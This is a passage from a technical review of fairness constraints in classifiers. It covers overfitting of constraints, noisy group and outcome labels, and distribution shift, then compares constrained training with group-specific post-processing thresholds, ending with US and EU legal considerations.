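In one experiment, Cotter and colleagues trained a linear model on the Adult data and required the TPR for each of four groups (Black, white, male and female people) to be at least 95 percent of the overall TPR. In the table, the violation is the largest shortfall in any group, and the standard errors are based on an assumed TPR of 0.6.

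| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives in the Black group | 345 | 42 | 179 |
| Standard error of that group's TPR | 0.026 | 0.076 | 0.037 |
| Violation, no constraints | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.056 |
| Violation, shrunk proxy mixture | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.056 |

The constraint brought no improvement on the test data. Cotter and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of Black positives. The rise from 0.018 to 0.056 is only about one standard error of the test rate, so it could be chance. The lack of improvement over the unconstrained model is harder to attribute to chance, because both models were tested on the same people and share much of the sampling error. If the Black group had the largest shortfall throughout, the constrained classifier accepted about 22 more of that group's 345 positives in training than the unconstrained one did. A similar improvement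 on the test data would have meant about 11 more of the 179, but there was none. Part of the training improvement therefore probably came from fitting the training sample.

Cotter and colleagues used the validation data to choose the step sizes, but this did not reveal the problem, because a rate based on 42 people is too noisy to distinguish a violation of 0.002 from one of 0.056.

This mixture was an exception, as the other eleven constrained classifiers in the experiment had test violations between −0.044 and 0.029. The failed mixture had not met its limits in training either. The linear program that shrinks a mixture finds one that meets the training limits if any mixture of the saved models does, so no mixture of the models from that run could have met them.

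### Separate data for the multipliers

A model with many parameters can overfit its constraints, just as it can overfit the labels, and so meet them on the training data but violate them on new data. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) reduces this risk by giving the two players of the proxy-Lagrangian game different data. The model player learns from one half of the training data. The multiplier player measures violations on the other half and raises a constraint's multiplier when the model violates that constraint there. This method treats the multipliers like the learning rate and other settings that developers already choose on held-out data.

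The method works because the held-out data can influence the model only through the multipliers, one for each of the m constraints. Suppose the program rounds the multipliers to a finite grid and always trains the same model for the same multipliers. The training half of the data then determines a finite list of possible models before the program uses the held-out half. For any one model, the rates in a large held-out sample are rarely far from those in the population. With N possible models, the chance that at least one is far off is at most N times as large, but the bound on the gap between held-out and population rates widens only in proportion to the square root of log N. Log N grows roughly in proportion to m and does not depend on the size of the network.

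With probability 1 − δ, the violations on new data exceed those on the n held-out people by less than

B √([m ln(10B′/ε) + ln(2m/δ)] / 2n),

where ε is the accuracy to which the program solves the game, B is the range of one person's contribution to a constraint, and B′ is the largest value of any loss. With four constraints, 10,000 held-out people, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and B = B′ = 1, the bound is 0.04. Constraints on small groups have a much larger B. In the running example, group B's positives make up a tenth of all people, so each has to count ten times for an average over everyone to equal the group's TPR. The bound then exceeds 0.4.

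The guarantee on accuracy still depends on how complex the model is. The theorems also assume either that the program finds the best model for any multipliers or that the loss and the surrogates are strongly convex. Cotter and colleagues tested simpler versions of the algorithms, which have no guarantees. They compared giving each player a different half of the training data with giving both players all of it, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. Each cell gives the test error, followed by the largest test violation in brackets.

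| Dataset | No constraints | Same data for both players | Separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities | 0.142 (0.300) | 0.173 (0.022) | 0.199 (−0.008) |
| Business matching | 0.156 (0.278) | 0.222 (0.073) | 0.221 (0.072) |
| Adult | 0.156 (0.075) | 0.156 (0.011) | 0.169 (0.005) |
| COMPAS | 0.353 (0.046) | 0.353 (0.038) | 0.378 (0.004) |

The constraints limited the FPR of eight groups of communities, limited the TPR of four groups on COMPAS, and applied the four-fifths rule on Adult. Using separate data for the constraints brought the violation near or below zero on three datasets, but raised the error by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, probably because the model learned from half as much data. On business matching, the method did not meet the limits even on the held-out half, where the violation was 0.040. Cotter and colleagues did not compare the method with the simpler remedy of using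 all the data and setting stricter limits.

In simulations with a minimum TPR of 97 percent, using separate data helped the largest network most and a linear model least. The COMPAS results suggest that this is because a large network can nearly meet the constraints on its training data without meeting them on new data. The COMPAS network had 50 hidden units, more than the task needs, and without constraints it exceeded the limits by only 0.004 on the training data but by 0.046 on the test data. When both players used the same data, there was almost no violation to correct, so the result was nearly the same as with no constraint.

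### Networks that fit every training label

Large networks can have the same problem as the boosted trees discussed earlier. A network that fits every training label has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 in each group, so it meets every limit on these rates. The multipliers then fall to zero and the constraints stop affecting training, although the gap between groups on new data can still be large. A surrogate based on the loss does not help, because the groups' average losses are nearly equal when every training example's loss is close to zero.

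In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) examined whether fairness constraints met in training held on new data, using a network that detects five conditions in chest X-rays. They measured the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over the conditions. They trained on about 179,000 images, validated on about 45,000, and tested on a separate 234 labelled by radiologists.

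| Fairness term in training | Training gap | Validation gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal losses | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalized odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Demographic parity penalty | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Equalized odds penalty on validation images | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |

The training column supports the argument. Even without a fairness term, the network had almost no gap on the training images, so a penalty had little to reduce. Cherepanova and colleagues also conclude from the test column that fairness terms can make a model less fair, but 234 images are too few to show this. Even if half the images showed a given condition, the difference between the two AUCs would have a standard error of about 0.05, as large as the test gap without a fairness term. On the much larger validation set, every method left a gap of about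 0.01 or less.

Cherepanova and colleagues' face-recognition results are stronger evidence, because they tested on 9,177 images of 1,000 people. The network was less accurate for women, so they changed the training loss to separate women's faces more widely. The gap in accuracy fell from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points on new photographs of people from the training set, but rose from 4.2 to 8.1 on photographs of people the network had never seen. A penalty on the difference between men's and women's losses closed the gap in training but barely changed it on new people.

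Applying the penalty to held-out images did not solve the problem. The penalty's gradient could change every parameter, so the network could overfit those images too. The two-dataset game uses held-out data only to set a few multipliers, but these act through surrogates on the training data, so the choice of surrogate matters. A difference in losses is nearly flat once the network fits the labels. The hinge surrogate for acceptances keeps rising with the score, so a growing multiplier can still lower the scores of group A's positives until some fall below the threshold.

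Another way to limit overfitting is to train fewer parameters under the fairness constraint. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) repeats the diagnosis by Cherepanova and colleagues and recommends fine-tuning only the network's last layer for fairness.

### Many small groups

A model can also satisfy a constraint on the groups the developer named while performing worse for others. When Cherepanova and colleagues tested the face-recognition network on a second dataset labelled by race, the version trained to help women was less accurate for all four racial groups. Accuracy fell by 4.6 percentage points for Asian people, who already had the lowest accuracy, and by 2.6 points for Indian people.

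Constraining every combination of race, sex, age and other attributes soon produces tiny groups. In one test on Adult, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* trained on 4,522 people and compared 228 overlapping subgroups, which averaged 4.9 positives each. With five positives and a TPR of 0.6, the standard error is 0.22, so a penalty on every observed gap would mostly make the model fit noise.

The paper's method, SAFER, mainly penalizes gaps that are too large to be explained by sampling error. For each subgroup, it compares two explanations of the decisions: that the subgroup and everyone else have the same TPR, or that each has its own. Twice the difference in log-likelihood between the two explanations gives a statistic Λ, which measures the evidence for a real gap. The penalty is a smooth version of

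max(0, |gap| − 1.96 × |gap|/√Λ),

which is zero unless √Λ exceeds 1.96, the usual cut-off for significance at the 5 percent level. The program treats the subtracted term as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise, the model could lower the penalty by making the estimate less certain instead of reducing the gap. A small additional term acts on every gap.

In the running example, Λ is 2.85 and the subtracted term is 0.232, slightly more than the gap of 0.2. Because the penalty is smooth, it still applies at about 4 percent of its full strength at the paper's settings. With ten times as many people and the same rates, the subtracted term would shrink to 0.073, and SAFER would penalize the remaining 0.127.

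The tests compared methods at settings that at least halved the average statistically detectable TPR gap. On Adult, SAFER had a log loss (the error of predicted probabilities, where lower is better) of 0.383, compared with 0.411 for a penalty on every squared gap and 0.427 or more for two FAIRRET penalties. On German credit data, where almost no gap was detectable, SAFER kept the log loss near 0.53 at a fairness weight of 20. Without the significance threshold, the log loss rose to 0.69, the same as a model that predicts 50 percent for everyone.

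The comparison on Adult favors SAFER in two ways. The fairness measure does not count undetectable gaps, and SAFER largely ignores them too. SAFER also uses a steep sigmoid around the decision threshold, while the three competing penalties use raw probabilities. Removing the sigmoid from SAFER made its results on Adult much worse, while removing the significance threshold mattered only at larger fairness weights. On COMPAS, removing the significance threshold made no difference, so the clearest evidence for the significance threshold comes from the German data.

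SAFER can leave a real gap mostly uncorrected if the gap is too small to detect. If a subgroup's TPR is around 0.7 and everyone else's is known precisely, a gap of 0.1 reaches the threshold only when the subgroup has at least about 80 positives. The smallest groups therefore get the least protection, and only more data about them would change that.

### Wrong group labels

All of these methods assume that the records show each person's group correctly. The records may be wrong if people prefer not to disclose their group, if the data are old, or if the developer guessed the group from a postcode. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, asked how far a classifier can violate a constraint for the true groups when it satisfies the constraint for the recorded ones.

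Their answer uses the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between two populations. If this distance between a group's true members and its recorded members is at most γ, the group's rates in the two populations differ by at most γ. When the true and recorded groups are the same size, the distance is at most the share of true members recorded as belonging to another group.

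In the running example, suppose a classifier accepts 40 of the 50 positives recorded in group A and 16 of the 20 recorded in group B, so both measured TPRs are 0.8. Suppose also that four of these 70 positives are recorded in the wrong group. Two recorded in B belong to A, and the classifier accepts them, while two recorded in A belong to B, and it rejects them. The classifier then accepts 42 of group A's 50 positives and 14 of group B's 20, so the true TPRs are 0.84 and 0.7, a gap of 0.14.

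That is the worst case. If the classifier instead accepts people whose group is recorded wrongly at the same rate as other members of their true group, the gap between the recorded groups is 0.86 times the gap between the true groups, so equal rates in the recorded groups mean equal rates in the true groups. A classifier that uses the recorded group as an input is unlikely to meet this condition.

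Wang and colleagues propose two corrections. The first requires the constraint to hold for every population within distance γ of the recorded group, so the developer needs to know only an upper limit on the share of wrong records. The second uses a small additional dataset with both true and recorded groups to estimate how often each pair of groups is confused in the records. The constraint must then hold for every assignment of people to true groups that fits these estimates. The second correction is less cautious, but it assumes the same confusion rates apply in the main dataset.

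In their tests, they deliberately recorded the wrong group for 10 to 50 percent of people. One test equalized TPRs between racial groups on Adult, and the other equalized TPRs and FPRs between education groups among 30,000 Taiwanese credit card clients. When the constraints were applied to the recorded groups, violations for the true groups grew with the share of wrong records. Both corrections met the constraints on average at every level, but they also made more errors, and the difference grew as more records were wrong. The correction based only on γ generally had the higher error.

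### Biased outcome labels

Errors in outcome labels can do more damage because these labels determine who counts as a positive. Suppose the lender's records are correct for group A, where the classifier accepts 40 of 50 positives and 10 of 50 negatives. In group B, 30 people repaid their loans, but the records list 10 of them as defaulters.

| Group B | People | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, recorded as repaid | 20 | 16 |
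| Repaid, recorded as defaulted | 10 | 2 |
| Defaulted, recorded as defaulted | 70 | 14 |

According to the records, the TPR in group B is 16/20 = 0.8 and the FPR is 16/80 = 0.2, the same as in group A, so the classifier appears to satisfy equalized odds. But it accepts only 18 of the 30 people in group B who repaid, so the actual TPR is 0.6. This could happen if the wrong records came mostly from one branch, whose customers the model learned to reject.

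Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give a formula for this situation:

true TPR = (1 − ε⁺) × recorded TPR + ε⁺ × recorded FPR,

where ε⁺ is the share of true positives that the records list as negatives. Here ε⁺ is 1/3, and the formula correctly gives 0.6. It works because the classifier accepts the misrecorded people at the same rate, 0.2, as the other recorded defaulters.

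This conflicts with the paper's assumption that errors occur at random among people with the same group and true label. If errors were random in this way, the ten misrecorded people would resemble the others who repaid, and the classifier would accept about eight of them. The true TPR would then be 24/30 = 0.8, the same as the recorded TPR, but the formula would give 0.625.

Random label errors can still mislead when they turn negatives into recorded positives. Wang and colleagues give an example in which group A's labels are correct and a quarter of group B's are wrong. Without a constraint, the classifier accepts all 200 of A's actual positives, 200 of B's 300, and no actual negatives. The recorded TPRs are 1 and 0.5, because the classifier rejects half of B's recorded positives. When the recorded TPRs are equalized at 0.5, the classifier accepts only 100 of A's actual positives, along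 with 100 of A's negatives, and still accepts 200 of B's actual positives. The true TPRs are now 0.5 and 0.67, so the constraint has harmed group A without any overall gain for group B.

With random errors, a developer can recover the true counts from the records:

accepted true positives = [(1 − ε⁻) × accepted recorded positives − ε⁻ × accepted recorded negatives] / (1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻),

where ε⁻ is the share of true negatives that the records list as positives. In group B, the classifier accepts 150 recorded positives and 50 recorded negatives, so the result is (0.75 × 150 − 0.25 × 50)/0.5 = 200, as it should be. Dividing by 0.5 also magnifies the sampling error.

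Wang and colleagues correct the training loss in a similar way. For a recorded positive, they replace the loss L₊ with

[(1 − ε⁻)L₊ − ε⁺L₋] / (1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻),

which equals the loss on the true label on average if the errors are random. For the fairness constraint, however, they use the earlier formula, which generally fails under random errors. On their own example it gives a TPR of 0.42 for group B instead of 0.67. They report that their corrections improved both accuracy and fairness, but the constraint needs the formula that fits how the errors arose.

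Both corrections require the noise rates for each group. A second loss in the paper needs only the sum ε⁺ + ε⁻, but its guarantee assumes that each group has equal numbers of positives and negatives. A lender might estimate the rates by rechecking a sample of its records, but this isn't possible for COMPAS because there is no reliable data on who commits crimes.

The correction is still needed when all groups have the same noise rates, although Wang and colleagues state that it is unnecessary for equalized odds in that case. Suppose a random 10 percent of labels are wrong in each group of the running example. Group A then has 50 recorded positives, of which 5 are false. Group B has 26, of which 8 are false, because it has more negatives to mislabel. The FPR therefore contributes more to the recorded TPR in group B than in group A.

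The harm can be large with standard tools. Wang and colleagues flipped 30 percent of the women's labels in Adult and used Agarwal and colleagues' reduction to constrain TPRs. The FPR rose from 47 to 84 percent for men, whose labels were all correct, and from 53 to 78 percent for women. Accuracy fell from 80 to 73 percent for men and from 92 to 88 percent for women. When two groups differ only in their label errors, the noisier group's recorded TPR is an average of its TPR and FPR. A classifier that treats both groups alike can match the recorded TPRs only if its TPR equals its FPR, which makes it useless.

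### Shift between training and use

Even if the training records are accurate, a constraint met in training can fail when the population changes, for example because a lender expands to a new region or a recession changes who repays. The argument that Wang, Guo and colleagues used for wrong group labels also gives a bound on the effect of such a shift. If the distribution of positives in each group after deployment is within a total variation distance of 0.1 of their distribution in training, each group's TPR can change by at most 0.1, so a TPR gap of 0.05 can grow to at most 0.25.

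Their first correction also applies here. The developer can require the constraint to hold for every population within the chosen distance, but the classifier will then make more errors. The developer also cannot tell from the training data how large the distance will be. Checking the TPR after deployment is difficult too, because a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

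## Comparison with adjusting thresholds after training

When the population changes, a lender with a constrained model has to retrain it, while a lender that uses post-processing only has to reset each group's threshold, which takes seconds. If post-processing is also as accurate as constrained training for any permitted gap in rates between groups, there is little reason to build fairness into training.

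### Choosing thresholds from ROC curves

The method of Hardt and colleagues starts with a set of past cases with known labels and groups, and a model trained without a fairness constraint. For each group, it draws a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR at every possible threshold. A very high threshold accepts nobody, which gives the point (0, 0). Lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right until it reaches (1, 1), where the classifier accepts everyone.

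The invented numbers used earlier for levelling down give three points on each group's curve. The thresholds are also invented.

| TPR in both groups | Threshold in A | FPR in A | Threshold in B | FPR in B | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.12 | −0.3 | 0.1375 | 38 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.2375 | 43 |

With a threshold of 0 for everyone, the TPRs are 0.8 and 0.6 and the classifier makes 36 mistakes. Each row of the table satisfies equal opportunity. The minimum number of mistakes at a shared TPR is a convex function of that TPR, so a program can find the best TPR by repeatedly narrowing the range. Here the best TPR is 0.7, which involves the same levelling down as an equality constraint in training.

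Equalized odds is harder because both groups must be at the same point on the plot. In this example, group A's curve lies above group B's everywhere between the two ends, so the only pairs of thresholds that work are those that accept everyone or reject everyone. Randomization lets a group reach points below its own curve. Both groups can then reach any point under both curves, and the best of these is group B's point with a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.1375.

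At a threshold of 0.4, group A has the right TPR, but its FPR of 0.12 is too low. To raise it, the lender can choose 3 percent of group A's applicants at random and approve a random 70 percent of them, ignoring their scores. Hardt and colleagues get the same effect by drawing one of two thresholds for each applicant. The average number of mistakes rises from 38 to 38.9, and nobody in group B benefits. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the lender bears the cost of poor scores for one group and so has a reason to improve them.

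Allowing a small gap makes the lottery unnecessary. If the TPRs and FPRs may each differ by up to 0.05 between the groups, the lender can choose thresholds that give TPRs of 0.7 in group A and 0.65 in group B and result in 37 mistakes.

Post-processing also works on a model that returns only yes-or-no decisions, but these contain much less information than scores. To reach equalized odds from the original decisions, the lender would have to randomly reject about 22 percent of the people accepted in group A and approve about 6 percent of those rejected in group B. This would result in 46.6 mistakes on average, compared with 38.9 when scores are available.

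### Why accurate probabilities are enough

If each score is the exact probability that a person is positive, given their record and group, then two people in the same group with the same score are equally likely to be positive, however different their records are. A rule that uses only the score and the group can therefore match each group's TPR and FPR under any classifier, including one trained under a constraint. The rule gives each applicant the decision that the classifier makes for a random person with the same group and score.

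Therefore, as Hardt and colleagues proved, no classifier can beat the best rule based on score and group. As *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) summarizes, this rule uses a separate threshold for each group, and equalized odds may require randomizing those thresholds.

In practice, scores are estimates. Hardt and colleagues compare the share of people above each threshold under the estimated and the exact scores, separately for each combination of group and label. If these shares never differ by more than d, the average loss of the post-processed classifier exceeds that of the best fair classifier by at most 2√2 × d. With d = 0.02 and a loss of 1 per mistake, the excess is at most 0.057, or about 11 extra mistakes among 200 people. The guarantee is weak unless the scores are very accurate in every group.

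### Two cases where thresholds fail

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple example to show that an accurate classifier may still be a poor starting point for adjusting thresholds. Suppose half of all people are positives. Ninety percent of the positives belong to group A, and 90 percent of the negatives to group B. One other feature, such as a clean payment record, matches the true label 80 percent of the time, independently of the group.

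Without a constraint, the most accurate classifier accepts everyone in group A and nobody in group B, and is wrong 10 percent of the time. Post-processing uses only the decision and the group, and here the group determines the decision. To equalize TPR and FPR across the groups, it has to ignore both, so it is wrong half the time. Training under the constraint could find a classifier that follows the payment record, which is wrong only 20 percent of the time and has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups.

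The choice of loss causes this failure. When training minimizes the number of mistakes or the hinge loss, the model's output does not depend on the payment record. An unrestricted model trained with the logistic loss or the squared error would learn the probabilities instead.

| Group | Payment record | Probability of being positive |
|---|---|---|
| A | clean | 0.97 |
| A | not clean | 0.69 |
| B | clean | 0.31 |
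| B | not clean | 0.03 |

Thresholds of 0.8 in group A and 0.2 in group B then accept exactly the people with clean records, so post-processing produces the same classifier as constrained training.

A better loss function does not help if the model is too simple. In the second case of Woodworth and colleagues, a linear model is limited to one feature. Training with the squared error still selects group membership, because it is the better predictor, and discards the payment record. Post-processing again produces a classifier that is wrong half the time. A limit on the total size of the weights can have the same effect.

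Woodworth and colleagues concluded that fairness has to enter the training process, but their own procedure still includes post-processing. It trains a classifier under an approximate fairness constraint on half of the data, then uses the other half to correct the remaining gap between groups. They also proved that learning the best fair classifier is computationally intractable in general, so their argument for constrained training is about what it could achieve with unlimited computation.

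### Unprocessing

These cases are deliberately extreme, and only evidence from real data can show whether similar ones occur in practice. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that most earlier comparisons could not settle this, for two reasons. Researchers usually required exact equality from post-processing while allowing other methods to deviate from it. They also compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could perform better because it started with a better model.

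To fix the first problem, Cruz and Hardt wrote post-processing with slack as a linear program. Its variables are each group's TPR and FPR, which must lie under that group's ROC curve and within the permitted distance of the other groups' rates. The first problem may explain why Agarwal and colleagues found that post-processing sometimes made more errors than their reduction.

For the second problem, Cruz and Hardt introduced "unprocessing", which takes the scores of a constrained model and sets each group's threshold to minimize mistakes, with no fairness constraint. Suppose, for example, that a constrained neural network makes 39 mistakes among 200 people with no TPR gap, and an ordinary boosted-tree model makes 36 with a gap of 0.2. Neither model is better on both measures. If the network makes 37 mistakes after unprocessing, one more than the trees, its scores are slightly worse than theirs.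 Cruz and Hardt would then expect thresholds on the trees' scores to do at least as well as the network at any permitted gap.

They tested this expectation on 11,000 models, using five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million people each, and a medical survey of 49,075 people. The 20 methods combined four kinds of model with either no fairness method or one of five, including exponentiated gradient, grid search and FairGBM. For each task they trained 50 versions of every method with different settings. They then picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, ignoring fairness, and set its thresholds for a range of permitted gaps.

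On every task, this one model matched or beat all 1,000 models at every level of equalized odds, within the 95 percent confidence intervals. The intervals were widest on the medical data, so that test was the weakest. Exponentiated gradient and FairGBM were the best of the competing fairness methods, but exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long as ordinary boosting on the income task, while solving the linear program usually took a few seconds. Models trained under a constraint also varied widely in how well they met it.

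The most accurate model after unprocessing came from ordinary training on the income and health-coverage tasks, but from a fairness method on the other three survey tasks. Two of those three models used a method that removes correlations with the group from the features, and the third used grid search. Cruz and Hardt interpret this as a sign that the fairness method found more accurate scores, possibly because it used more computation. The study therefore supports choosing the most accurate scores and then setting thresholds, but a developer may still want to include constrained models among the candidates.

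The test conditions also favored adjusting thresholds. Boosted trees estimate probabilities well on large tables, and each survey task had at least about 120,000 validation records for setting a few thresholds. A small lender with only 20 positive examples in one group would set them much less reliably. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. Applying the thresholds requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, so the result does not apply to a lender that cannot use that information.

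### Benchmarks that leave thresholds out

*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), the largest benchmark of training-time methods, does not address the dispute because its 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets did not include a threshold method. The best overall trade-off came from HSIC, a penalty on the statistical dependence between predictions and group membership, although it did less well on images. Adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the group from the classifier's predictions, gave erratic results. The main comparison used demographic parity and a related measure, so it provides little evidence about TPR and FPR gaps.

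The benchmark is more useful for identifying datasets on which no method can show much of an advantage. On several standard datasets, models trained without any constraint already had small or unstable gaps. On the survey task of predicting who moves house, the TPR gap between racial groups averaged only 0.2 percentage points. When Cruz and Hardt compared only Black and white people, they also found TPR and FPR gaps below one point on that task and on predicting employment.

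Newer penalties continue to improve on older ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, penalize the difference between the groups' whole distributions of predictions. Their measure is

−log[(∫pq)² / (∫p² × ∫q²)],

where p and q are the two groups' distributions. It is zero only when they are identical. On four tabular datasets and one of images, they report smaller gaps in acceptance rates and TPRs than with earlier penalties, and less sensitivity to the penalty's weight. But progress over other penalties does not show that a penalty is better than thresholds.

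### Several criteria at once

Post-processing has also improved and can now limit gaps in precision and error rates at the same time. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) first choose a target TPR and FPR for each group from the region under its ROC curve. For precision, they try a range of fixed central values and keep the best result, much as Celis and colleagues did. They then reach the targets by combining thresholds with a small share of random decisions, as in the lottery for group A.

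The method was tested with a limit of 0.05 on the gaps between groups in acceptance rate, TPR, FPR and precision. The table compares it with a method by Xian and Zhao that limits only the gaps in TPR and FPR.

| Data | Criteria | Accuracy | TPR gap | FPR gap | Precision gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | None | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| COMPAS | TPR and FPR | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
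| COMPAS | All four | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Census income | None | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Census income | TPR and FPR | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Census income | All four | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Reducing the gaps in TPR and FPR lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on both datasets and widened the precision gap, as Chouldechova's identity would suggest. Satisfying all four criteria lowered accuracy by seven points on one dataset and ten on the other. Little of that loss is due to the method, since choosing the best rates directly on the test data gave almost the same accuracy.

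In another test on the census data, Jiang and Dobriban required the gaps in TPR, precision and the share of rejected people who are positives to be at most 0.1. Accuracy fell from 78 to 57 percent, and the FPR gap, which they had left unconstrained, grew from 0.09 to 0.57. They compared their method only with other post-processing methods, so their results do not show whether constrained training would have found a better compromise.

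### Thresholds that do not carry over

Evidence from ordinary use is less favorable to adjusting thresholds than Cruz and Hardt's results. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tested Fairlearn's threshold method in eight evaluations, including recidivism, lending, health and education, with up to three kinds of model in each. Under equalized odds, the largest gap in error rates between groups shrank in 15 of the 21 combinations of model and evaluation. The gap shrank in 12 of the 14 combinations where it had been above 0.2, but in only three of the seven where it had been below 0.1. With boosted trees on agricultural loans, the gap rose from 0.073 to 0.177.

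Two problems with the setup explain many of the failures. One is that some groups were tiny. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the gap between the highest and lowest group often depended on them. For boosted trees without a constraint, the largest gap in error rates was 1.0 with these groups and 0.296 without them.

The other problem is that Fairlearn's documented examples set thresholds on the same data that trained the model. A random forest fits its training data almost perfectly, so its scores there are a poor guide to its scores for new people. On the student data, a demographic parity constraint increased the random forest's acceptance gap from 0.235 to 0.363, while setting the thresholds on held-out data reduced it to 0.007. Constrained training has the same weakness when a network fits every label, but the problem is easier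 to fix with thresholds because setting a few of them on held-out data does not require retraining the model. However, holding data back made the improvement smaller in all four comparisons with logistic regression and boosted trees.

The reported accuracy losses, which reached 16 percentage points, are a poor measure of how much the fairness constraints reduce accuracy. The adjusted thresholds maximized balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and the true negative rate), whereas the original models used the default threshold. On one set of consumer loans, this difference helped raise the share of borrowers predicted to default from under 4 percent to about 40 percent in every income group. Randomization also caused identical runs to give different decisions until the author fixed the seed for Fairlearn's random draws.

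Researchers still disagree about which stage is best in general. Popoola and Sheppard cite earlier work for the claim that training-time methods reduce bias most effectively. But *Where to Intervene?* (2026) reports that post-processing gave the largest and most reliable reductions in disparity for models trained on synthetic data generated with differential privacy. The most consistent method changed only decisions close to the threshold. Equalized odds post-processing was also stable, but a version designed to preserve calibrated probabilities was much less reliable.

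Both conclusions can be correct in their own settings. Synthetic records may distort the relationship between features, groups and labels, so a constraint met on them may not hold for real people. Post-processing instead corrects the finished model's outputs. Where the dataset is large and accurate and the decision can depend on the group, the study by Cruz and Hardt is the strongest evidence, because it matched both the slack and the quality of the scores. On this evidence, a developer in that position has little reason to train under a constraint.

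### Knowing the group when deciding

Many developers do not know each person's group when making decisions, which group-specific thresholds require. Constrained training needs this information only for the training data, which Han and colleagues give as a reason for studying training-time methods. In the running example, lowering a single threshold for everyone to −0.3 would raise group B's TPR to 0.7 but leave group A's at 0.8 or higher. Constrained training can also change how people are ranked by changing which features count.

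Post-processing does not always require knowing a person's group. Menon and Williamson's formula uses only the probability that a positive with the applicant's features belongs to each group, which a second model can estimate. *CAFP* (2026) queries the trained model twice for each person and averages the results, so the prediction no longer depends on the recorded group. Averaging does not guarantee equal TPRs, because the other features can still differ between groups.

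The distinction matters under American law. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it unlawful for employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, which closely resembles using group-specific thresholds. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination on these and other grounds, so a separate threshold for each race would be very hard to defend. The act does not adopt the four-fifths rule, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* points out, so a lender cannot assume that meeting that ratio is enough.

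Constrained training avoids explicitly setting different thresholds for each group, but that alone does not make it legal. Even if group membership is not an input, the best constrained classifier uses it indirectly, through features that correlate with it. Lenders may also lack the group labels they need to train under a constraint or to measure the gap in true or false positive rates. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids them to ask applicants about race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgages.

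In the European Union, the main obstacle is data protection law, which restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. Sex and age are not in this category. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, made an exception for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Providers of these systems may process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other systems.

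The conditions in the 2024 text seem to suit constrained training better than thresholds. Providers must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. With constrained training, a developer can delete the data after training, but a system with a separate threshold for each ethnic group needs every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it operates.
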